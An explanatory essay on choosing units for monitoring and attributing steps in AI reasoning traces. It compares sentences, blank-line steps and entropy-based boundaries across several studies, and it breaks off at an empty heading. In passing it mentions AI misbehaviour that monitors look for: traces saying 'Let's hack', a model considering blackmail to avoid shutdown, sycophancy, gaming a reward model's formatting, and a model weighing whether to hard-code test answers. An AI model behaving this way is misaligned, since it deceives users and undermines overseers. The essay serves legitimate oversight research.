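# Choosing the unit for monitoring and attributing steps in AI reasoning traces

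## Reasoning traces and why they are divided into units

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer. The model generates this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People first obtained reasoning traces by prompting ordinary models to think out loud. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write at length before they answer, and usually reward them only for the result. The traces can be long. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analysed 20 traces that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote on hard mathematics questions. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

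Overseers read this text because it may show how a model reached its answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that models built on the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading systems, must pass any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning through the trace, and so use it as a kind of working memory. They also warned that traces are incomplete, since some relevant reasoning may never reach the text. Dividing a trace into units cannot recover that missing reasoning. The text may also be getting less informative. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured how well models reason without a trace and how far they can control what a trace contains, and expect monitoring through traces to become harder as models scale. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and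 colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tested frontier models before release for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and found that many of the properties that monitoring relies on were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

### What monitoring and attribution look for

Monitoring means reading a trace to detect errors or misbehaviour. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things effective monitoring can detect. The reader is now commonly another language model. According to Taylor and colleagues, this model may review the system's actions, its trace or both. The evidence is sometimes explicit, as in the traces Korbak and colleagues cite that contain phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

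A monitor can give a single verdict on a whole trace, which may be enough if the only decision is whether to block an action. Checking the verdict or correcting the reasoning also requires knowing where in the trace the problem occurs (localisation). *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a method in which several models evaluate the same trace, first splits the trace into steps so that a model that reports a possible defect can cite its location, such as step 14. Process reward models also require this division, because developers train them to score the individual steps of a solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with outcome reward models, which judge only the final answer and so provide one coarse signal for a long chain of reasoning.

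Attribution means measuring how much a piece of the trace contributed to the final answer or to later pieces. This contribution can be hard to judge from the wording. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) describe two passages from one trace on a geometry problem. Both raise the possibility that the model has made an error. The first left the probability of the model's eventual answer unchanged. The second identified a sign error in the position of a single point and increased that probability from about 52% to about 94%.

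There are two common ways to measure such effects. Leave-one-out removal deletes or masks one piece and records what changes. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete each piece in turn, run the model over the remaining text, and record how the log probability of every later piece shifts. Resampling cuts the trace at some point and generates many continuations to see where they end up. Du and colleagues express the result with a quantity from reinforcement learning. Let *s* be the prompt plus the trace so far, and *a* the next step. *V(s)* is the probability that a continuation from *s* reaches a chosen outcome, such as the model's original answer, and *Q(s, a)* is the same probability once *a* is in place. The importance of the step, called its advantage, is

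*A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)*.

The model's true probabilities are out of reach, so Du and colleagues estimated them from 50 continuations at each step.

Both procedures require the researcher to decide first how much text to delete, or step over, at a time. The researcher could use single tokens, but Bogdan and colleagues point out that these are less coherent than sentences. A unit is whatever piece of text the researcher labels, scores or removes as one item. Researchers also use the terms "steps", "thoughts", "chunks" and "nodes". Wei and colleagues prefer "unit" because it does not imply a particular size, and in their method the user sets the size.

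### One trace divided in five ways

Suppose that a user asks a model to write code that removes duplicates from a list, and that the model can see the tests its code must pass. It writes:

> The tests only check three lists, so I could hard-code the answers. But the user asked for code that works on any list. Sorting puts duplicates side by side, so I'll do that first.

Hard-coding the answers means typing the three expected outputs into the program, which would then pass the tests but fail on any other list. The trace is short and clear, but the number of units in it depends entirely on the kind of unit used.

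| Way of dividing | Number | What the pieces are |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph breaks | 1 | The whole trace |
| Sentences | 3 | (1) The tests only check three lists, so I could hard-code the answers. (2) But the user asked for code that works on any list. (3) Sorting first puts duplicates side by side, so I'll start there. |
| Clauses | 5 | (1) The tests only check three lists, (2) so I could hard-code the answers. (3) But the user asked for code that works on any list. (4) Sorting first puts duplicates side by side, (5) so I'll start there. |
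| Claims | 4, plus a stated intention | (1) The tests check only three lists. (2) The model could hard-code the answers to the tests. (3) The user asked for code that removes duplicates from any list. (4) Sorting a list puts its duplicates side by side. Intention: the model will begin by sorting the list. |
| Inferential moves | 3 | (1) From the small number of tests to the possibility of hard-coding. (2) From the user's request to the rejection of hard-coding. (3) From the effect of sorting to the plan to sort first. |

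Some of these counts are open to dispute. "That works on any list" is a relative clause inside a larger clause, and counting it separately gives six clauses. The intention to start by sorting is counted separately from the claims because a claim is a proposition that can be true or false, whereas "I'll start there" announces what the model is going to do. The conclusion of the second inferential move, "so I should not hard-code", does not appear in the trace. A reader infers it from the word "but" and from what the model does next.

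The first three rows of the table are segmentations in the strict sense, since they divide the text without changing its words. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) instructs its segmenting model to put every character of the trace in exactly one segment, and requires that the segments, joined in order, reproduce the original. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives looser instructions, with one step for each actual reasoning action and repetitions and hesitations kept. But its template specifies "what the model is doing" at that moment, so the segmenting model may describe the text instead of copying it as *Apriel-Reasoner* requires. Claims depart further from the original because they have to be rewritten to make sense alone. Inferential moves connect contents and may not correspond to any separate stretch of text.

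The choice of unit affects what a researcher can measure. If 30 of 50 continuations produce code that works for any list when the trace is cut after the first sentence, and 48 of 50 do when it is cut after the second, then the second sentence's advantage for producing general code is 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36. If the trace is divided at paragraph breaks instead, it is a single unit, and the method can only compare the whole trace with no trace.

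### Boundaries, labels and links

Where to divide a trace into units is one of three decisions that discussions of "reasoning steps" often conflate. The others are what label to give each unit and which units depend on which others. Argument mining, the branch of language processing that extracts arguments from ordinary prose, has long treated these decisions separately. Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, sort earlier work into three subtasks: finding the argument components and their boundaries, classifying them (as claims or premises, for example), and linking them by relations such as support and attack. Finding the components includes excluding text that isn't part of an argument, so unlike the segments in *Apriel-Reasoner*, their units need not cover the whole document.

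In the example trace, a researcher might choose sentences as units and then have each one labelled. Bogdan and colleagues use eight labels, including "fact retrieval" and "plan generation". The third sentence arguably deserves both, since it states what sorting does and then gives a plan. The researcher can pick the dominant label, allow two, or move the boundary. Links between sentences are a separate question from labels, since the second sentence counts against the option raised in the first whether or not either has been labelled.

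Work on reasoning traces makes the same separation, though not always prominently. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) cuts traces at every double line break, then uses a small classifier to assign each piece one of 13 types, such as verification or problem restatement. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has language models segment a trace, then label the pieces, then find the links between them. Human annotators who tested the *ReasoningFlow* scheme agreed very well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89 for labels and 0.92 for links, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is good evidence that people can apply the labels and links consistently, but it doesn't show whether they would have put the boundaries in the same places, because they all worked from a segmentation that one of the researchers had made beforehand.

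Some systems make all three decisions in a single pass, which makes the decisions harder to inspect. Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla (2026), in *Designing and Analysing Argument Mining Pipelines*, reviewed 164 studies and found that the tasks differ in name and function across systems, and that units range from tokens to whole sentences. Two research groups that both report that they "identify reasoning steps" may therefore have solved different problems.

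### What one could ask of a unit

The most basic requirement is that different people, or the same program on different days, identify the same units. A rule that splits the trace at double line breaks meets this easily, at least when a program applies it.

A unit should also serve only one function. If one unit both raises a shortcut and gives the reason against it, a label or score for that unit will be ambiguous. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) identifies this problem with line breaks, which can combine distinct steps when several sentences share a line.

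Attribution also requires units that can be removed or replaced cleanly. If we delete the clause "The tests only check three lists" from the example, the trace opens with "so I could hard-code the answers", a fragment that a model would seldom produce. Any change in the model's behaviour might then come from the broken grammar as much as from the missing content. When Bogdan and colleagues replaced sentences by resampling them, the new sentence often meant the same as the old one, in which case we learn little from comparing them about whether the old one mattered. Their measure of importance therefore counts only replacements that differ sufficiently in meaning.

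A unit used for monitoring must contain enough context for someone to judge it. A reader can't judge whether "So I'll start there" is sound without knowing where "there" is. *StepWiser* (2025), which trains models to judge reasoning step by step, reports that splitting at double line breaks can put an explanation in one chunk and its equation in the next, leaving neither with enough context for the judge to evaluate it alone.

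Finally, there must be few enough units to make analyzing a long trace practical. Leave-one-out removal needs about one run of the model per unit. Resampling needs far more; at the 100 continuations per sentence that Bogdan and colleagues used, their average trace would require over 14,000. Du and colleagues, who cut at double line breaks, found that small Qwen3 models in thinking mode wrote hundreds of steps per trace and sometimes more than a thousand. They dropped responses with over 600 steps, which left 81% of the total. Labeling is less demanding, though Belkhiter and colleagues still needed more than six minutes to annotate an average trace on competition mathematics. The number of possible links grows fastest, because any unit may depend on any earlier one. One model that Lee and colleagues studied averaged 456 units per trace on such problems, which makes roughly 100,000 possible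 pairs.

These demands can conflict. Splitting at double line breaks is easy and repeatable, but it makes the example trace a single unit that serves several functions. Splitting into clauses separates those functions but leaves some pieces that nobody can judge out of context. A rewritten claim includes its context but is not in the model's own words, so a researcher who wants to delete it must first decide which part of the trace it came from. The conclusion of the second inferential move is unwritten, so there is no text to delete. How much each problem matters depends on what the overseer wants to find out.

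Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasoning step. Belkhiter and colleagues list four approaches in the literature. Some work divides traces into tokens or sentences, which Belkhiter and colleagues consider too small for mathematics, where a step often takes several sentences. A larger group uses paragraphs, because many models put a blank line between thoughts without being told to. A third approach, dynamic segmentation, has the model emit special markers as it writes, or places boundaries according to the model's uncertainty about the next token. The fourth prompts a model to divide the output into steps. Belkhiter and colleagues chose the blank line, mainly because it appeared to be the most widely adopted. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also splits traces at blank lines, but acknowledges that segmentation strategies have had little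 empirical validation.

The list mixes sizes of text (sentences and paragraphs) with procedures for placing boundaries (dynamic and prompted segmentation). A prompted model could return sentences, clauses or whole paragraphs, depending on its instructions. The list does not include clauses, claims or inferential moves as units in their own right.

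## The case for sentences

Researchers who divide traces into sentences defend the choice mainly on practical grounds. In a post accompanying *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and Macar observe that a text usually has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens. Their own traces have about 29 tokens per sentence. They add that a sentence often states a single proposition, so they suspect it is a meaningful logical unit. They call the sentence a "reasonable starting point" and expect that later work may find better ways to divide a trace.

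Sentences also require little theory, because a researcher can split text at full stops without first deciding what counts as a reasoning step. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), which uses language models to split ordinary texts into meaningful chunks, defaults to sentences because they involve "the weakest structural assumptions" while still yielding coherent pieces.

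Some direct evidence supports the claim that sentences mix fewer steps than paragraphs. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorts pieces of traces by the mental process they express, and normally treats the text between blank lines as one piece. When it split 100 randomly chosen traces into sentences instead, the share of pieces with exactly one kind of process rose from 73.2% to 89.0%, and the average number of pieces per trace rose from 111.7 to 182.3. Almost any finer division would reduce mixing, so the result supports choosing sentences over paragraphs but not over clauses. The study kept paragraphs because the overall mix of processes changed little and sentences cost 1.63 times as much to annotate.

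### How *Thought Anchors* measures a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues make the most developed case for sentences because they show what a researcher can do with them. They took 10 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and had R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a DeepSeek model, produce one correct and one incorrect solution to each. GPT-4o then labelled every sentence in the 20 traces by function. Active computation, such as arithmetic, accounted for about a third of the sentences and fact retrieval for a fifth. Plans made up 15.5%, and uncertainty management, which covers confusion and backtracking, made up 14%.

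One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits each and gets 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. Sentence 13 introduces a different approach, converting the number to decimal, which eventually leads to the right answer.

Some earlier studies measured the importance of a step by interrupting the trace and making the model answer at once. If the answer changes after a certain sentence, that sentence gets the credit. This method misses sentence 13 because the model has only proposed the conversion at that point, so its forced answers are still wrong. The method favours the sentence in which a result appears over the one that started the calculation.

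**Resampling.** Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish. For a sentence *Sᵢ*, they generate 100 continuations that start after it, and 100 that start just before it, so that the model has to write a new sentence *Tᵢ* in its place. Each set of continuations gives a distribution of final answers. Let *p(A)* be the distribution when the original sentence stays and *p(A′)* the distribution when the model replaces it. The importance of the sentence is

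*importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]*.

*D_KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

*D_KL[P ‖ Q] = Σₐ P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) )*,

where the sum runs over the possible answers *a*. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and otherwise positive. In the hard-coding example, suppose that 96 of 100 continuations write general code when the sentence about the user's request stays in place, and only 60 of 100 do when a different sentence replaces it. With natural logarithms, the importance is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.96) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.04), or about 0.64. The score has no sign. A sentence that made hard-coding more likely would also score above zero, so a researcher has to look at the answers themselves to see which way it pushed.

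The condition *Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ* restricts the comparison to replacements that differ in meaning from the original sentence. A small embedding model turns both sentences into vectors, and the replacement counts as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8. Bogdan and colleagues chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between originals and replacements, so about half of all replacements pass. In one replacement for sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, which is the same plan in other words, and it reached the correct answer. In another, it began to write out the first digit in binary and reached a wrong answer. Only the second shows what would have happened without the plan. The estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements pass the filter.

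Sentences that generate plans or manage uncertainty scored highest. Sentences that perform active computation or retrieve facts scored lower, although together they make up more than half of the total. Bogdan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

**Attention heads.** Bogdan and colleagues next examined the model's attention heads, the components that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. For each head, they calculated how much attention every sentence receives from later sentences, excluding the four immediately after it. Some heads, called "receiver heads", concentrate on a few sentences, mostly those involving planning, uncertainty management and self-checking. Resampling, by contrast, gave self-checking sentences low importance.

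To test whether receiver heads matter to the model's reasoning, the researchers disabled 512 of its 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they chose the heads with the strongest concentration, and to 37% when they chose others from the same layers. When they disabled 256 heads, the difference between the two choices was about four percentage points, well within the margin of error.

**Masking.** Finally, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how far the model's predictions for each later sentence shifted, again with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They used the resulting map of links between sentences mainly to study the base-16 problem, not to rank types of sentence. The map connects the model's decision to recheck its first answer (sentence 12) to the point where it arrives at 19 bits instead (sentence 43), and to its explanation that leading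 zeros do not count (sentence 66). Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that masking makes the model process information unlike anything it normally receives.

### Whether agreement between the methods favours sentences

Bogdan and colleagues argue that the three new methods support one another. To compare them, they also used resampling to measure links between pairs of sentences. They checked how much more often a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears when the earlier sentence is kept. In one trace, a plan to count the 4s in the units column raised the probability of the sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39.

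The correlations are positive but modest. A sentence's receiver-head score has an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences under resampling, and the correlation is positive in 18 of the 20 traces. The average correlation between receiver-head scores and masking is 0.19. Masking and resampling correlate at about 0.2 over all pairs of sentences, and at 0.34 for sentences that are near each other. At a rank correlation of 0.2, one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. The methods evidently detect something in common, but researchers who each used a different one would often pick out different sentences.

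Even a much higher correlation would be weak evidence for sentences in particular, because Bogdan and colleagues applied every method to the same sentences and tested no other unit. Paragraphs, clauses or blocks of 29 tokens might have produced as much agreement, or more. A fair comparison would repeat the analysis on several units and control for their size, since averaging over longer pieces removes noise, which can itself raise a correlation. In an online discussion of the paper, the researchers mentioned more direct evidence that tokens in the same sentence tended to receive more similar attention than tokens in different sentences. They have reported no formal results on this, and they would also need to rule out the simpler explanation that tokens in the same sentence are closer together.

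The findings about sentence types may not extend beyond mathematics. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, applied the methods to invented criminal cases in which a model had to decide between guilt and innocence. Some sentences again had a large effect on the verdict, but most of these recalled facts of the case. Attention correlated only weakly with importance under resampling (0.23), and the measures picked out largely different sentences. Some apparent links between distant sentences may also have come from repeated wording, such as "The prosecution says", rather than from reasoning. This was a five-day training project with 18 ambiguous cases, and it used different models for different methods, so it is weak evidence against the agreement between measures that Bogdan and colleagues found. It is still a reason not to assume that plans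 are always the important sentences.

Other researchers have since applied sentence-level resampling to misbehaviour. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) applies it to cases in which a model goes along with a user's wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.50 for high importance, 87% of the sycophantic traces contained at least one high-importance sentence, compared with 13% of the correct ones. Those sentences were most common between 5% and 15% of the way through the trace. Simple classifiers using the model's internal activations detected them with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85%. This suggests that an overseer could catch sycophancy at a particular sentence while the model is still writing.

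Other influences are spread across the trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) gave models hints about the answer to a question and found that the rate of hinted answers rose gradually through the trace, with no single sentence at which the model switched. Ranking individual sentences would show little about such an influence, even if each score were accurate. Macar and colleagues also resampled traces in which a model considers blackmail to avoid being shut down. Sentences about self-preservation, which a human reader might take for the motive, had the least influence on what the model did, and sentences that set out plans or identified leverage had more. They list the unit of analysis, with a question mark, among the difficulties of interpreting reasoning models, but they continue to use sentences.

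### An experiment that compares sentences with other divisions

Liu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Think in Sentences*, compared sentences with alternatives, but their aim was to test whether models perform better when the text marks where sentences end. They placed a special marker after every sentence in a prompt's worked examples so that the model would copy the pattern in its own output. With these markers, Qwen2-7B's score rose from 73.9% to 81.7% on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 38.1% to 50.6% on DROP, a reading comprehension test. Larger models gained less. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 95.0% to 95.3% on GSM8k and from 75.1% to 79.1% on DROP.

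Liu and colleagues then varied the placement of the markers. Placing one every 4, 8 or 128 tokens reduced the benefit. The best fixed spacing was between 32 and 64 tokens, which covers the usual length of a sentence in the test data, but placing markers at actual sentence ends worked better. The same number of markers at random positions helped a little, but considerably less than markers at sentence ends. The researchers conclude that the sentence is the natural unit of model reasoning.

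The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it had no condition with markers at the ends of clauses or paragraphs. A second experiment had mixed results. It compared Llama3-8B fine-tuned on marked text with a model trained to pause by producing ten dummy tokens, which have no connection with sentence boundaries. The model trained on sentence markers scored higher on three tests of knowledge, but the one trained to pause scored higher on GSM8k, MATH and DROP, the tests that depend most on reasoning.

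The experiment also tested performance rather than oversight. Liu and colleagues measured whether a model answered correctly, while an overseer wants to know which part of a trace caused the answer or contains the misbehaviour. Markers could help a model keep track of its text without making any sentence easier to judge or remove. The largest gain was on DROP, which the models answered without writing out their reasoning, and the markers there mostly divided the passage the models had to read. At most, the results suggest that sentence boundaries mean something to the model, which gives researchers some reason to cut there rather than mid-sentence.

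### Sentences that do two things

A single sentence can perform two functions. Suppose a model writes, "x should be 17, but I should double-check." The first half states a result and the second proposes to verify it. If the sentence turns out to be important, a researcher will want to know which half made it important.

Whether a sentence counts as mixed depends on the labels. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) has a "Verify" category that includes both conclusions with "should be" and phrases such as "Let me double-check", so a sentence containing both has one function under that scheme. Lee and colleagues would give the same sentence two functions, because they treat a conclusion and the planning that begins a verification as separate nodes. A researcher can also allow several labels for each sentence, as Bogdan and colleagues did in their instructions to GPT-4o.

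Extra labels describe the sentence better but do not divide its score between the result and the check. Resampling replaces both together. If the model writes "So x should be 17" instead, it keeps the result and drops the check, which would show what the check contributes. However, the filter for meaning may discard this replacement because it is too similar to the original. Resampling only the text after "17" would fix this, but the unit would no longer be a sentence.

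Defenders of sentences can answer that the problem is uncommon. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* found that 89% of sentences contained one kind of process. But the remaining 11% may matter disproportionately, because a model that changes course often states what it is leaving and what it will do next in one sentence. In sentence 12 of the base-16 trace, the model doubts the answer of 20 bits and also proposes two ways to check it. The published transcript labels this sentence only as uncertainty management, one of the two highest-scoring types.

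### Formulas, lists and very short sentences

Much of a reasoning trace isn't ordinary prose. Formulas, lists and code often have no full stops, so a program that looks for sentences has to rely on line breaks or guess. In the base-16 transcript, "So, the number is:" is one unit and the sum that completes it is the next, so neither states a proposition alone, but "Let me count the digits:" stays together with the digits that follow. One sentence works out three powers of 16, while the five multiplications after it are separate units. A method that compares the importance of these units is comparing different amounts of reasoning, and the differences are due to punctuation.

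Liu and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model also placed sentence markers inside Python code, and that it scored 62.8% on a programming test, compared with 56.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. They think the model used line breaks in code much as it used the ends of sentences in prose. This shows that a model can extend its division of text to code, but not that a line of code is a step in the reasoning. Liu and colleagues also tested only one program for finding sentence ends.

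Other researchers object that sentences are too small. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) instructs a model to keep a plan and its immediate execution together, and to merge remarks such as "Wait" or "Let me check" with the text around them. *SafeRBench* (2025), which evaluates the safety of traces, asks for chunks that make sense on their own, and warns against splitting at every sentence, heading or bullet point. A sentence such as "Hmm, let's see", which appears near the start of the base-16 trace, gives an overseer nothing to assess.

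Yet merging a plan with its execution would have hidden the main finding of *Thought Anchors*. If sentence 13 and the arithmetic after it were one unit, nobody could tell that the proposal in sentence 13 mattered more than the calculation. Researchers who start with sentences can still group them later. Bogdan and colleagues did this, using the sentences that receiver heads attend to as the starting points of larger chunks, such as computing the decimal value (sentences 20 to 33) or noticing the discrepancy (sentences 42 to 45).

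Whether sentence scores can be added to score a passage depends on the measure. With the advantage measure that Du and colleagues use, the scores of consecutive sentences add up exactly to the score of the passage they form, because the value after one sentence is the value before the next. The divergence scores in *Thought Anchors* do not add up this way, so a researcher who wants the importance of a whole passage has to replace the passage and measure again.

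## The case for paragraph breaks and boundaries taken from the model

Boundaries can be taken from the model itself, either from the blank lines it writes or from the points where its prediction of the next token is most uncertain. Full stops, by contrast, follow the conventions of written English, whichever model is writing. The main advantage of taking boundaries from the model is that nobody has to interpret the trace before dividing it. When a second model divides a trace, the units partly reflect that model's reading of the text.

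### The blank-line rule

The rule of cutting a trace at every double line break grew out of work on process reward models. In 2023 OpenAI published PRM800K, a dataset of mathematics solutions split into steps by newlines and labeled step by step by human annotators. The accompanying paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), describes a reward model that scores each step after its last token, so a program has to be able to find where the step ends. Annotators stopped at the first incorrect step, so the labels for a wrong solution locate its first mistake, but only to within a step. If that step contains three calculations, the label doesn't show which one failed.

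Later researchers kept the convention, often with a blank line instead of a single newline. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* defends it by citing PRM800K, whose annotations suggest that these breaks often coincide with changes of subgoal. This is weak support because the annotators judged steps whose boundaries were already set.

The practical case is stronger. Splitting at blank lines takes little compute, is repeatable, and works while the model is still writing. A program can stop the model at the next blank line, score the step, and then let the model continue, which is impossible if another model has to read the finished trace before dividing it.

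However, the rule now applies to very different text. Most solutions in PRM800K have fewer than 20 steps. *StepWiser* found that current open models that reason at length produce more than 150 blank-line steps per trace, of only about 30 tokens each. That is almost exactly the average sentence length in *Thought Anchors*, so "paragraph" is a misleading name for these steps.

Some researchers doubt that the exact boundaries matter. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), which introduced OmegaPRM, treats any run of consecutive tokens as a valid step and aims to divide each solution into 16 pieces. The paper notes that many steps in Math-Shepherd, an earlier dataset divided by rule, lack coherence, and hypothesises that a process reward model can learn without cuts based on meaning. This is plausible when the labels come from running continuations,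 because each label then describes all the text up to the cut, wherever the cut falls, but it is less plausible when an overseer wants to judge the piece between two cuts.

### Boundaries where the model is uncertain

Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Entropy measures how widely it spreads these probabilities. At position *t* it is

*Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)*,

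where the sum runs over the possible tokens *v*. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as more tokens become plausible.

In the hard-coding example, after "Sorting first puts duplicates side by", the model might give "side" a probability of 0.98 and two other words 0.01 each. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.11. After the first sentence, the model might give "But" a probability of 0.4, "So" 0.3, "That" 0.2 and "Hard" 0.1. The entropy is then 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 1.28. If the threshold for a boundary is 1.0, only the second position qualifies.

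Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More Bang for the Buck*, use this threshold to divide the training data for EDU-PRM, a process reward model, by entropy. To produce the data, a language model writes a solution by choosing the most probable next token. Where the entropy exceeds 1.0, the solution splits into two branches, one beginning with the most probable token and the other with the second most probable. Each branch continues in the same way to the next uncertain position, so the solutions to a problem form a tree. The text between two uncertain positions is a fragment, and its label depends on whether the solutions that contain it reach the correct answer, so nobody has to judge the fragment directly. Opening brackets and similar symbols don't count as boundaries, because their entropy can reflect formatting.

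Cao and colleagues evaluated the result on ProcessBench, a collection of math solutions with known errors. They retrained two earlier methods on the same problems and included Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a strong published model. The percentages below show how often each 72-billion-parameter model correctly judged whether a solution was right.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
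| EDU-PRM | 94.2 | 88.4 | 77.2 |
| EDU-PRM with random sampling between boundaries | 71.0 | 76.4 | 69.7 |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained | 74.5 | 77.8 | 71.0 |
| OmegaPRM, retrained | 90.5 | 79.8 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 96.0 | 87.8 | 79.8 |

EDU-PRM came close to Qwen's model on GSM8K and OlympiadBench and slightly beat it on MATH. Its training used 7,500 problems and about 1.42 million examples, which Cao and colleagues put at 1.5% of the step-level data reported for Qwen's model. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of EDU-PRM did much worse, scoring between 51.7% and 56.2% on test sets where guessing would give about 50%.

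We can learn little from these results about whether entropy finds good units. ProcessBench is designed to test whether a model can find the first incorrect step, but Cao and colleagues used it only to test judgments of whole solutions. The version in the second row of the table also uses the same rule for boundaries, but between them it samples tokens at random instead of taking the most probable one. Its accuracy on GSM8K is 23 points lower, and it does slightly worse than Math-Shepherd on all three sets. The boundaries alone therefore can't explain EDU-PRM's success.

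Researchers also have to choose the threshold. Cao and colleagues chose 1.0 as a good balance between how finely it divides the text and how efficiently the model searches for solutions. A researcher with a different purpose might choose another value and get a different number of units from the same trace. Computing entropy also requires the model's probabilities, which an overseer who has only the finished text can't recover.

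*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) applies entropy boundaries to reinforcement learning. GRPO, a common training method, gives every token in an answer the same credit, based on the final result. PRPO adds a score from a process reward model for each segment of the answer. To find the segments, it takes the five tokens with the highest entropy and drops any that fall within ten tokens of a cut it has already kept. An answer therefore has at most six segments, however long it is.

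Ding and colleagues then changed only the placement of the cuts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on competition mathematics and measured its accuracy on 500 test problems. The model reached 64.4% with entropy boundaries, 29.8% with segments of equal length, and 2.4% with random cuts. GRPO without segment scores reached 61.2%. They suggest that arbitrary segments mix correct and incorrect reasoning, so any reward for the segment misdirects some of the credit.

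This is better evidence for entropy boundaries than the ProcessBench results, and it suggests that the OmegaPRM hypothesis doesn't extend to training that rewards every token in a segment. But accuracies of 2.4% and 29.8% mean that training broke down, so they are a poor measure of how much worse the units were. The proposed explanation also doesn't account for the large gap between equal and random segments, since neither follows the meaning of the text. With only six segments, even the entropy-based ones could mix good and bad reasoning in a long answer. Ding and colleagues didn't test blank lines or sentences, so the experiment shows only that entropy did better than arbitrary cuts.

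### The objection to rigid steps

Zheng and colleagues object that splitting at newlines or other fixed markers often conflicts with the structure of the reasoning. A badly placed cut can lead a process reward model to penalise a valid step merely because it is incomplete. They consider this especially serious for code, where lines depend on one another and belong to larger structures.

Suppose the model in the hard-coding example starts to write its program. A line that opens a loop over the sorted list isn't right or wrong until the model has written the body of the loop, so a reward model that scores each line may give it a low score because it is incomplete. If the reward model scores the whole function instead, one score covers the sorting, the loop and the comparison of neighbouring items, and a low score doesn't show which of them is faulty. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the field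 has no principled way to determine where a thought begins and ends, but they don't measure how often a badly placed boundary lowers the score of a valid step.

Zheng and colleagues also warn that a model in training can learn to exploit a reward model's preference for certain formatting. This risk matters more when the model's own layout sets the units. A model rewarded for each step could, in principle, gain by moving its blank lines without improving its reasoning. They report no case of this, but an overseer who relies on blank lines lets the monitored model control how much text each verdict covers.

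They propose several remedies, including boundary markers that a model learns to write and reward models that score units of several sizes. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had already tried the first in *Beyond the First Error*. They replaced every line break in about 2,000 traces with a space and had a language model divide the text again, merging related steps and keeping distinct ones separate. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the result so that it would mark such steps as it wrote. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, traces averaged 12,908 tokens and 25.8 steps. That is about 500 tokens per step, compared with roughly 30 for the blank-line steps in *StepWiser*. Steps of this size may give a judge enough context, but they are too long to show which sentence changed the direction of the model's reasoning.

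*StepWiser* used a similar procedure on shorter solutions. Its rules require each chunk to serve one purpose, so a new chunk starts when the model moves, for instance, from solving for a variable to verifying the answer. After fine-tuning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 6.0 chunks per solution, down from 9.6 blank-line steps, and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 6.8, down from 9.9. Accuracy hardly changed, so a model can evidently learn to mark such boundaries without reasoning less well. But the boundaries reflect these rules and the judgement of the larger model that divided the training examples, which removes much of the original reason for trusting the model's own layout.

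Sometimes the boundaries make little difference. Yang and colleagues had their reward model choose among ten solutions to each of 30 AIME problems, with at most two correct solutions per problem. It picked a correct one 53.3% of the time when they divided the solutions at words that signal reflection and 50.0% of the time when they divided them at blank lines, a difference of one problem. However, the test was not very sensitive to boundaries, because a solution's overall score was its score at the final step.

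### Checking a result under other boundaries

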